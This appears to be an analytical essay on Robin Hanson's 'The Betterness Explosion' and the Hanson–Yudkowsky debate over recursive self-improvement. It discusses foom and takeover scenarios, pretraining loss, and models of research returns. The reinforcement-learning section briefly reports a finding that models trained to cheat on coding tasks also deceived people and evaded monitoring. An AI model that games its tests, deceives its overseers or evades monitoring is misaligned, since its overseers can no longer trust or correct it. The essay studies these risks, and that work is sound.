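# Robin Hanson's "The Betterness Explosion" (2011) and the case against recursive self-improvement

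## What "The Betterness Explosion" argued

"The Betterness Explosion" is a short essay by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 21 June 2011. Hanson was responding to people who expected an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in machine ability caused by machines designing better machines. He used a parody to argue that they had given too little reason to expect one.

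Hanson begins by saying that everybody wants the things around them to be better, yet billions of people struggle every year to make just a few things slightly better. Perhaps this is because nobody has found the right general theory of betterness. Someone who discovered the basics of such a theory could use it to improve his own health, wealth, looks and work habits, and also to improve the theory itself. After several rounds he would have a much better theory, which he might then apply to starting a business, choosing investments, winning elections or raising an army. He could soon own, rule or conquer the world. It would therefore seem very important that the first person to find a good theory of betterness be kind and generous.

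Hanson grants that this sounds silly because we have little reason to think that a useful general theory of betterness exists to be found. "Betterness" is mostly a concept about us and what we want, and it may not match any feature of the world that people could make powerful discoveries about. But he says that some intelligent, well-meaning people worry about nearly the same story with the word "intelligence" in place of "betterness".

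### Good, Yudkowsky and foom

The idea goes back to 1965, when I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

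Much of this argument's force comes from the definition. A machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines, but Good's steps don't establish how much better each new machine would be than the last, or what would happen with a machine that beats people at only some things. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) observes that Good is easiest to understand if one assumes a single, unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to both machines and people. Thorstad accepts that assumption for the sake of argument and attacks the claim about growth, while Hanson uses his parody to attack the assumption.

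By 2011 the best-known defender of the idea was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He and Hanson had been co-bloggers at Overcoming Bias, where they argued about AI from June to December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange. The debate took its name from Hanson's post of 10 November 2008, "AI Go Foom". Tired of waiting for Yudkowsky to set out the argument, Hanson summarized it there himself. In his summary, a machine can rewrite all its own code and redesign its hardware, while people cannot do the same with their brains. A mind that works on improving itself gets faster at it as it gets smarter. Whatever grows faster wins in the end, however far behind it starts, so, the argument went, a single computer might go from below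 human level to world-conquering in a few days. Yudkowsky described it differently in his reply, saying he expected a curve that stays flat below some threshold of ability and shoots up above it.

"Foom" is the fast, local version of an intelligence explosion, in which one AI far surpasses everyone else within weeks or less. On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky gave the timescale as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He wrote that the AI would be far smarter than anything else and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. Ten days later he loosened the timing, writing that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it.

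Recursive self-improvement drives foom. An AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. An example that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint from the December post shows how this differs from ordinary invention. If someone asks a capable AI to write a chess program, the AI writes one and is itself unchanged. But if someone asks for a better way to store and retrieve memories than algorithm X, and the AI's own memory runs on X, the AI can install the new algorithm in itself and work on the next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky argued that humans have never done this. Writing and science changed what people know and how they find things out, but the human brain still has the same parts as the brains of the first farmers.

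Yudkowsky used a bond to show what the loop might do to growth. If the owner spends the $10 interest each year, the total interest received, y, grows linearly with time, y = m·t. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of growth depends on how much has already built up, dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows exponentially, y = e^(m·t). Yudkowsky thought the future would contain a feedback loop that the past had lacked, and he used these equations to explain why he did not expect past trends to continue. He did not think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving equations like these.

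### From the blog to the stage

Hanson had told similar stories before. In November 2008 he asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving one another that it plans to keep them to itself until it can burst out and take over the world. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. In February 2010 he told a similar story about cities. The land around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006 by one estimate, mainly because of how the city is organised, and nobody understands that organisation at a deep level. Hanson imagined some very clever people finding a mathematical theory of cities, designing a perfect one, selling the land for trillions and spending the money on a war machine.

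Hanson wrote that nobody fears this "city-ularity" because nobody believes in a theory of cities that arrives in a flash of insight. Cities work well when people get many details right, and he thought the same of minds. He described minds as vast structures with intricately interdependent parts, so gradual improvement works best. The 2010 post is in some respects more informative because it explains the difficulty by the interdependence of parts, while Hanson mostly asserts the difficulty in the 2011 post.

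*The Betterness Explosion* came out on 21 June 2011, according to a list of Hanson's writings in Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. Eight days later, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* gives the date of the debate as Wednesday 30 June 2011, but 30 June was a Thursday that year. Hanson wrote on Sunday 3 July that the debate had taken place on Wednesday, which makes it 29 June.

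Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had, and Hanson argued against it. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson put little weight on this, remarking that contrarians usually win such debates. Near the end, he repeated the comparison from the blog that intelligence, like betterness, is a name for a vast range of things we care about. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

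### The reasoning, step by step

After the joke, Hanson writes in the Overcoming Bias post that when we call something intelligent, we mainly mean that it is broadly capable, mentally or computationally, in ways that matter for its tasks and goals. It has many useful capabilities, rather than one called "intelligence" that produces the others. He therefore says that people who predict an intelligence explosion use the word to mean little more than betterness, or at least mental betterness, which he takes to be most of the betterness we care about.

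Making something broadly smarter therefore requires improving a wide range of its capabilities, and Hanson says there is generally no easy or fast way to do that. Most theories that help people improve capabilities cover a fairly narrow range of them, and very general theories that are also useful are quite rare. He concludes that before taking the fear of a runaway machine especially seriously, "we'd sure want some clearer indications that such a theory even exists".

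The remark about usage does not establish this conclusion by itself, because a single method might still improve all the abilities that a word covers. Whether such a method exists is a question of fact. The argument depends on the premise that general theories are rare, and Hanson offers no cases or data for it in the post. He gave some support on 3 July, in a summary of his position that links back to the post and is reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He wrote that, according to research on innovation, most value comes from many small innovations. Innovations with a wider scope are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Since intelligence covers basically all mental tasks, an innovation that improved it as a whole would have about the widest scope possible.

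In Hanson's parody, the explosion starts when someone has a powerful theory of intelligence and builds a creature from it. One reader in the Overcoming Bias comments objected that software could improve by trial and error, and that a general theory would speed this up but wasn't necessary. Yudkowsky's view didn't require one grand theory either. At Jane Street he guessed that getting from the science of the day to a working AI would take about ten more major insights, "definitely not one" and probably not a hundred. The parody therefore makes the opposing view look more extravagant than it was. In the July summary, Hanson asked how large and powerful the undiscovered insights might be, and no longer spoke of a single theory.

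The parody is about people who improve themselves. The post mentions companies and nations only in passing, as things that people sometimes call intelligent. Hanson is also known for arguing that an ordinary corporation is already a superintelligence of sorts and improves itself only slowly, but he made that argument in a March 2023 interview with Hanania. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists the interview as "Waiting for the Betterness Explosion".

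### The drugged person

Hanson allows one exception to the rule that broad improvement is slow. If something has been artificially limited in a way that reduces many of its capacities at once, removing that limit can improve many of them at once. His example is a person so heavily drugged that they can hardly think. Many of their mental abilities may suddenly improve when the drug is gone.

This does not require a theory of intelligence. The person could already reason, remember and plan, but the drug was suppressing all three. Giving up the drug only restores those abilities, and it works only once, so the exception does not lead to a runaway process.

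Hanson speaks of "artificial restrictions", of which the drug is a clear case, but he gives no way to tell them from ordinary limits. A computer program might be bad at many tasks for one reason, such as too little computing power or training data. Relieving that shortage could improve many abilities at once, as sobering up does, and could do so repeatedly if more computing power or data kept arriving. The post does not settle whether this would count as removing an artificial restriction or as the broad improvement that Hanson thought so hard to achieve.

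### What Hanson concedes

The post is much less sceptical about AI than its tone suggests. Before describing the scenario he rejects, Hanson sets out two milder ones that he does not dispute. The future world and many of its creatures may eventually be more mentally capable than we are in many ways, and the rate at which the world becomes more capable may increase, as growth rates have over history. He was more emphatic in the following weeks. At Jane Street he said he expected much of society's knowledge and intelligence to move into machines within a century, and in the July summary he wrote that future superintelligences will exist.

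He does not call even the feared scenario impossible. In reply to a reader at Overcoming Bias who thought a theory of betterness an empty notion, he said that such theories can exist but are unlikely to add great power. He told the Jane Street audience that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, that somebody ought to be working on it, and that their dispute was over how probable it was. The post itself gives no probability. (In 2023 Hanson told Hanania that he put the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world at less than 1%.)

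The post also makes no dated forecast of what AI will or will not do, so no deadline can pass and prove Hanson wrong. Good, by contrast, judged in remarks collected at organism.earth that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. Hanson's conclusion also depends on the evidence available at the time. He asked for signs that a general theory exists, and a reader could agree that there were none in 2011 but change their mind if some appeared later.

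### Three claims to test

We can test the predictions that a reader who believed the post would have made. The post rests on three claims, and some could be right and others wrong.

Hanson treats intelligence as many abilities rather than one. If that is right, AI should advance skill by skill, through methods suited to each, and a system that becomes much better at chess should not become much better at law as a result. A general method that kept raising performance across very different tasks would count against his view, unless the method amounted to removing a handicap.

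"The Betterness Explosion" argues that self-improvement does not lead to runaway growth. Hanson can accept that AI will help people build better AI, because tools have always helped people build better tools. He would expect the help to add up gradually over years, with each round of improvement taking about as much effort as the one before, or more. Faster progress alone would not refute him, since he allows that the whole world may speed up. The evidence against him would be stronger if AI systems caused most of the improvement in AI and each generation made the next come sooner.

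The post argues least for its claim that no single system would leave the rest behind, which follows almost automatically if nobody has a secret theory that would give them a decisive advantage. Hanson defended the claim at more length in the debates with Yudkowsky. If it is right, several developers should stay close to one another as useful advances spread between them, and one project is unlikely to pull away from all the others at nearly everything. The claim could hold even if Hanson were wrong about the nature of intelligence, because a powerful general method would not let any one developer take over the world if every developer could copy it. He made a similar point in July 2011, when he noted that the advantages of silicon and self-modifying code over biological brains would be available to all the competing teams.

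## Whether intelligence is one thing or many

The best short objection to the parody in "The Betterness Explosion" is still a reader's comment under the 2011 post on Overcoming Bias. The reader told Hanson that a general theory of betterness would need a single mechanism that could be turned up to improve a cup of tea, a car and a planet. No such mechanism could exist, so the reader called the theory an empty concept. But a mechanism that supports many kinds of intelligent behaviour is a reasonable idea. If so, the silliness of a general theory of betterness has no bearing on whether intelligence has such a mechanism.

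Hanson answered that a comprehensive theory of intelligence is pretty much a comprehensive theory of betterness, and just as unlikely to add great power. The reader gave up, complaining that Hanson had used the empty concept again. The complaint has some force, because mental abilities may share a mechanism in a way that tea, cars and planets don't. The same brain makes the tea and designs the car. Still, an idea can make sense without matching anything real. Hanson's parody cannot settle the remaining factual question of whether changing one thing in a mind or a program can improve many different abilities at once.

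### The general factor

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued over much the same question in autumn 2026. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport, and made his case in writing in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026).

One of Pinker's arguments is close to Hanson's premise. Pinker, as quoted in Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), objected to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to dull humans to smart humans to AI. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can know only what observation and experiment have revealed.

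Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that his case needs nothing more. He also reviewed Pinker's past forecasts. In 2022, AI models could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then another. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 solved the trophy problem easily, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

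This record counts against Pinker's forecasts more than against his description of intelligence. Even if a mechanism is good at some problems and bad at others, its successor can be better at nearly all of them. Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), on 23 November. The critic Hollis Robbins, writing as Ayn Rand in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), asked "Smarter at what?" of Alexander's smarter machine and gave Pinker the point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir.

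Alexander answers that abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between the scores. Alexander cites similar findings in rats, primates and birds, and suggests that the differences between species may be due largely to how many neurons they have.

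But correlated scores do not prove a single cause. If 100 mental skills vary independently from person to person, and every test draws equally on a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25 skills and their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. If people take ten such tests, the single factor that best accounts for their scores will explain about 55 per cent of the variance, because (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 0.55. This would look like a strong general factor even though these people have no general ability, only 100 separate skills, as Hanson would expect. Anyone who wanted to make them broadly smarter would have to improve the skills one by one.

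Even if the general factor reflected a real common cause, that would not refute Hanson. His premise is about how hard it is to raise a particular person's ability, and the general factor only describes how people differ from one another.

Alexander says the same pattern holds for AI. Across generations, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast political events best, often without having been trained for those additional skills. *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, written when GPT-4 was current, argues that we should not expect this to hold in general. Humans have a general factor largely because they all have approximately the same architecture, and AI systems need not. GPT-4 might pass the bar exam, but it could not represent a client over several meetings because it had no long-term memory. A Minecraft-playing agent called Voyager could mine diamonds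 but could not build a house because it saw so poorly. Both failures were specific to the systems of that time, but the essay's broader point still matters because the size of a general factor depends on which tasks the tester includes, and written tests leave a lot out.

A general factor across generations of AI models might also reflect little more than the amount of computation that went into them. Later models have generally been trained with far more computing power and text than earlier ones, and this alone could raise every score together. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, reading speed will correlate with running speed because older children read and run faster, although neither skill helps the other.

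That would spoil the result for a psychologist looking for the structure of the mind, but it makes the result more relevant to Hanson's claim. Unlike a child's age, the amount of computation used to train a model is under the developer's control. If computation drives all the scores, then it is a single thing that someone can change to improve many abilities at once.

Hanson's premise may also be a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion than it seems. Good's argument requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, but that machine could be hopeless at jokes or law. Even if intelligence is many separate abilities, the explosion could start from a few of them. Thorstad allows that it may be possible to restate the argument without the concept of general intelligence. But if Hanson's premise is true, it does rule out the same process making the machine good at everything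 else, as the story of world conquest requires.

### Predicting text

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This objective doesn't refer to law, chess or arithmetic, but it pushes the model to acquire many such skills at once because the text comes from people doing all these things. For example, a model that can do a sum will be better at predicting the last line of a worked sum.

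In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, draws the conclusion most opposed to Hanson's. He says the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He grants that from afar modern AI might look like older software, built from diverse techniques that each target a specific capability.

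Pretraining loss measures how badly a model does at this prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 1/2, "like" 1/4 and "chocolate" 1/8. The three logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39 per token. Perplexity is e raised to the loss:

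perplexity = e^1.39 ≈ 4

On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The same numbers measure compression, because a good predictor can store text in fewer bits by giving short codes to likely words. A loss of 1.39 equals two bits per token.

Researchers had linked this quantity to general ability before OpenAI did. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) plotted language models' average benchmark scores against the bits they needed per character of text, overall and in three separate areas, and fitted straight lines to the results. Pachocki's post of 22 November 2026 added figures from OpenAI. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76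 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 is a drop in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI took these measurements on text from its own codebase. They calculate that the loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026. A model's skill at predicting one company's code would have little to do with its skill at mathematics if the two abilities had to be improved separately. But the series is short, and Pachocki's mathematical models went through a second stage of training that the loss does not measure.

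Since the debates with Hanson, Yudkowsky has written that he too underestimated how general simple systems would be. He called it an unpleasant surprise that systems with so little architectural complexity could generalise, and that they improved so fast with more computing power. He wrote that reality had turned out further from Hanson's position on this question than his own had been. But this was awkward for Yudkowsky as well, because people had found a general method that greatly improved many abilities without the recursive self-improvement he had expected to be necessary.

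### Kaplan's reply

Pachocki wanted AI companies to use perplexity and other measurements to set common limits on how far they would go before they could better understand and monitor their systems. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it does not cover the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code or solving science problems and a scoring rule rewards successful attempts.

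Kaplan's best evidence is a set of OpenAI models with nearly the same loss. GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability and o1 scores 142.5, as the Chinese technology desk 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports, while o3 reaches 149. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's post, gives the losses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
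|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o because of better pretraining, while o3 scored twenty-two points higher than GPT-4o because of reinforcement learning, with almost no change in loss. A limit based only on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models also improved at nearly constant loss, from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7.

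Kaplan also worries that if loss were used as a limit, a company could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker, and that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, had already raised the related problem that companies' scores are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently and use different data.

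These problems concern a regulator. Kaplan's figures matter for Hanson's premise because they show at least two ways to raise a model's overall score, though that is far fewer than a separate method for every skill. The index alone cannot settle whether intelligence is one thing or many, because an average over many tests can rise when only some of the scores do.

Reinforcement learning looks more like Hanson's picture than pretraining does. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, according to 凤凰网科技, and building them one after another resembles the piecemeal work he described. Yet the effects of narrow practice can spread. 极客慢生活 cites an Anthropic finding from November 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also deceived people and evaded monitoring, though nobody had trained them to do so. This suggests that a model's abilities and dispositions are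 connected.

### Is scale a theory?

Hanson could reply that researchers have found a very expensive way to make models more capable, but no theory of intelligence. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. According to the paper, new capabilities came from doing more or less the same thing at ever larger scales, without scientific breakthroughs. This would be consistent with Hanson's claim that there was no easy or fast way to make something broadly smarter, since increasing pretraining a millionfold is not easy.

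Yudkowsky unintentionally gave some support to this reply. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, he remarked when OpenAI published its graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Developers know that their method works, but they have nothing like the deep understanding that the hero of Hanson's parody uses to conquer the world.

The reply defends Hanson's conclusion about the lone discoverer but not his reasoning, which was that each capability needs separate work. With pretraining, the developer pays for computing power and data, and the capabilities improve together. Broad improvement may still be slow, but because computing power and data are expensive.

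Researchers can also find ways to reach the same loss with less computation. A method that halves the computation is a single discovery that helps with everything the model does, and Hanson thought discoveries that broad were rare. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who says that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from such efficiency gains. So scale is an input, as Hanson's defender says, but research can change how much intelligence a given scale produces.

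### Is it all sobering up?

The other defence uses Hanson's exception for the drugged person, whose many abilities return when the drug wears off. Much recent progress fits this description well. Raschka writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. On this view, o1 was much the same model as GPT-4o, but later training let it use abilities it already had.

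Calling GPT-4o handicapped risks explaining away every possible result. GPT-4o lacked the training that produced o1, but no one had restricted it. If we can call anything a handicap once removing it has helped, then every broad improvement removes a handicap, and no evidence could count against Hanson.

The exception needs a test that someone can apply without knowing how large the gain was. In Hanson's example, the drugged person already had the abilities, and recovery stops when the drug is gone. This suggests asking whether a model could already do the tasks at least occasionally before the change, and whether the improvement levels off.

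The evidence from the reasoning models is mixed. Their nearly constant loss suggests that they started from much the same knowledge, which favours the handicap story. This is weak evidence, because the loss would not reflect a new skill learned in the second stage. A better check would be to give the earlier model hundreds of attempts at each problem and see whether it ever succeeds. The handicap story does worse on the second question. The index rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, and by another 6.5 to o3. The smaller second step could mean that the recovery was nearly over, but two steps are too few to tell.

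Pretraining fails the test much more clearly. GPT-3.5 was not a suppressed version of the models that now prove theorems. The improvement also hasn't stopped for good, as it would in a recovery. OpenAI's loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, after the long lull between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A defender of Hanson could fit this into the exception only by counting a shortage of computing power, data or training as an artificial restriction. By that standard, ignorance would also be an artificial restriction, and education would remove it. Hanson's claim would then be impossible to refute, but it would no longer be a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, because a machine could make itself broadly smarter by removing one such restriction after another.

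## Whether self-improvement speeds itself up

Hanson's second claim rests on how ordinary self-improvement is. People and firms have always used their abilities to improve those abilities. A student who learns how to study learns everything afterwards a little faster, including better ways to study. In firms, good managers hire better managers, and engineers build tools for building tools. Yet people and firms still improve gradually. If this kind of loop were enough to cause runaway improvement, it should have done so already.

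### UberTool and Engelbart

In "Fund UberTool?", the 2008 post about the imaginary company, Hanson describes how its tools would improve one another. Tool A helps engineers improve B, B helps them improve C, and C helps them improve A. Economies are full of such loops. Occasionally a group of tools forms an especially tight loop and improves very fast for a while, but Hanson writes that these bursts usually run out quickly. He counts at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

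A day later, in "Engelbart as UberTool?", Hanson gave a real example. Douglas Engelbart, the engineer behind the computer mouse, proposed in 1962 that a team should build computer tools, use them to become more productive, and use that productivity to build better tools. Engelbart had picked the right technology decades early. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and remote shared editing, but it did not come close to taking over the world, and other people turned its ideas into products. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a big community of builders and users.

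Hanson later extended the argument by describing firms as slowly improving superintelligences. A large firm can do things that no individual can, and it has a strong incentive to make itself more capable.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains, which did most of the design work. A mouse saves its user a few seconds of pointing, but the hard part of designing a better mouse happens in the brain. Firms have the same problem because they cannot redesign their employees' brains or make a thousand copies of their best engineer.

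The point about copying has held up well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares the hours worked by the company's researchers with the running time of its coding agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' hours. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. An ordinary firm could not recruit and train three new employees for each existing one in a summer. An AI company can also switch all its agents to a better model at once, whereas an ordinary firm has to retrain its staff one at a time.

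So AI labour can grow in a way that a firm's workforce cannot, but fast growth speeds up progress only if the extra research keeps producing large enough improvements.

### The returns to research

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much additional thinking a mind gets back when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one more on average and grows if each releases slightly more than one.

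Yudkowsky's main evidence came from evolution. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Natural selection produced the difference within several million years, and the later steps were apparently not much harder than the earlier ones. He inferred that the returns to improving a mind do not fall off steeply. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from brains, and the returns to improving software may be quite different.

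A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. Hold computing power fixed, and let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power can do. Let R be all the research that has gone into the software so far, and suppose that

S = R^r

The exponent r is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when accumulated research doubles. Now let AI do all the research. More efficient software means more AI work per day, so research accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

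dR/dt = c·S = c·R^r

To double S, the AI must multiply R by 2^(1/r). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but the AI now works twice as fast. The time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two go as follows:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
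| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

With r = 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that, according to the equation, infinitely many fit into about 41 months. Real software would reach some limit first, though it might improve enormously before then. With r = 1, growth is exponential, and with r = 0.5, efficiency rises by the same amount each year.

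Recursive self-improvement happens in all three rows, because each AI builds a successor that is better at research. Hanson is right that it does not run away only if r is at most about 1.

Sceptics often point out that ideas get harder to find, and Thorstad makes this a main objection to an intelligence explosion. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But an 18-fold rise is only about four doublings, and chip density doubled some twenty times over the same period. This gives an r of roughly 20/4 = 5, far above the threshold. Ideas can get much harder to find while returns stay high enough for a runaway, provided that each improvement adds enough new researchers. Better chips did not add researchers in the 1970s because people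 were still doing the research.

### Estimates of r and the need for computing power

Direct estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that r was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.

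The model's results vary widely across that range. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 34 months at r = 0.4 and 7 months at r = 3.6. At the middle value of 1.2, the second takes 10.7 months and the third 9.5, which is a runaway in the mathematical sense, but a slow one. Davidson and Houlden expect faster progress because full automation would also give research a large initial boost. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that more than three years of progress would then happen in less than one.

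None of these figures is very reliable. Researchers have usually estimated r from periods when computing power was also growing. If larger experiments produced some of the improvement, crediting all of it to research effort overstates what r would be if computing power stayed fixed.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. When they counted total computing power, the estimate was 2.58, which means researchers can make up for the shortage fairly easily. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to about zero. In that case, adding even a million AI researchers would do little without more computing power.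 The dispute is largely about whether small experiments can reveal what works in large models.

OpenAI's September report contains a small piece of evidence on how scarce computing power is. In August, new security rules restricted work on Astra, the company's most capable class of models. In the following week, the computing power allotted to certain Astra training runs fell by 59.2 per cent, and runs on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. The researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. But any company would try to keep expensive chips busy, so this does not establish how much additional chips would speed up research.

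### When only part of the work gets faster

The model also assumes that AI does all the research, and relaxing that assumption changes the result greatly. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 of those days' work 100 times faster. That work now takes 0.8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 20.8 days and is about 4.8 times faster. Even if AI were infinitely fast, the project would be only 5 times faster. If AI made 99 per cent of the work 100 times faster, the project would be about 50 times faster, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

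If, as Hanson's account of Engelbart suggests, good tools depend on thousands of small lessons from users, then improving them requires waiting for those users. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a related argument in his March 2026 essay *Lossy Self-Improvement*. He accepted that models are becoming central to their own development but expected friction in the process to cancel much of the gain. Someone who expects an explosion can answer that AI may eventually take over the slow tasks too, or find ways to do without them.

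### Measuring AI's help with research

The evidence on how much AI speeds up researchers has changed quickly. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of them. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The programmers nevertheless believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys on the subject.

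METR started a larger trial later that year but concluded in February 2026 that its design no longer worked, because many programmers were withholding tasks they did not want to do without AI. In the data METR collected, programmers from the first trial finished about 18 per cent faster with AI and new recruits about 4 per cent faster, though both results were compatible with no effect. The withheld tasks were probably those where AI helped most, so the true benefit was probably larger.

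By autumn 2026 the agents were far more capable. The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The heaviest users ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

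Success on tasks does not translate directly into faster research. A researcher might hand every three-hour task to an agent, spend half an hour checking each result, and redo the failures by hand. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the average task would take 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours, barely less than the original three. At 46 per cent it would take 2.1 hours, making the researcher about 1.4 times as fast as without the agent. Agents working in parallel could do better, but harder tasks also need more supervision. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI warned that overall progress was unlikely to increase as fast as its figures for code and experiments.

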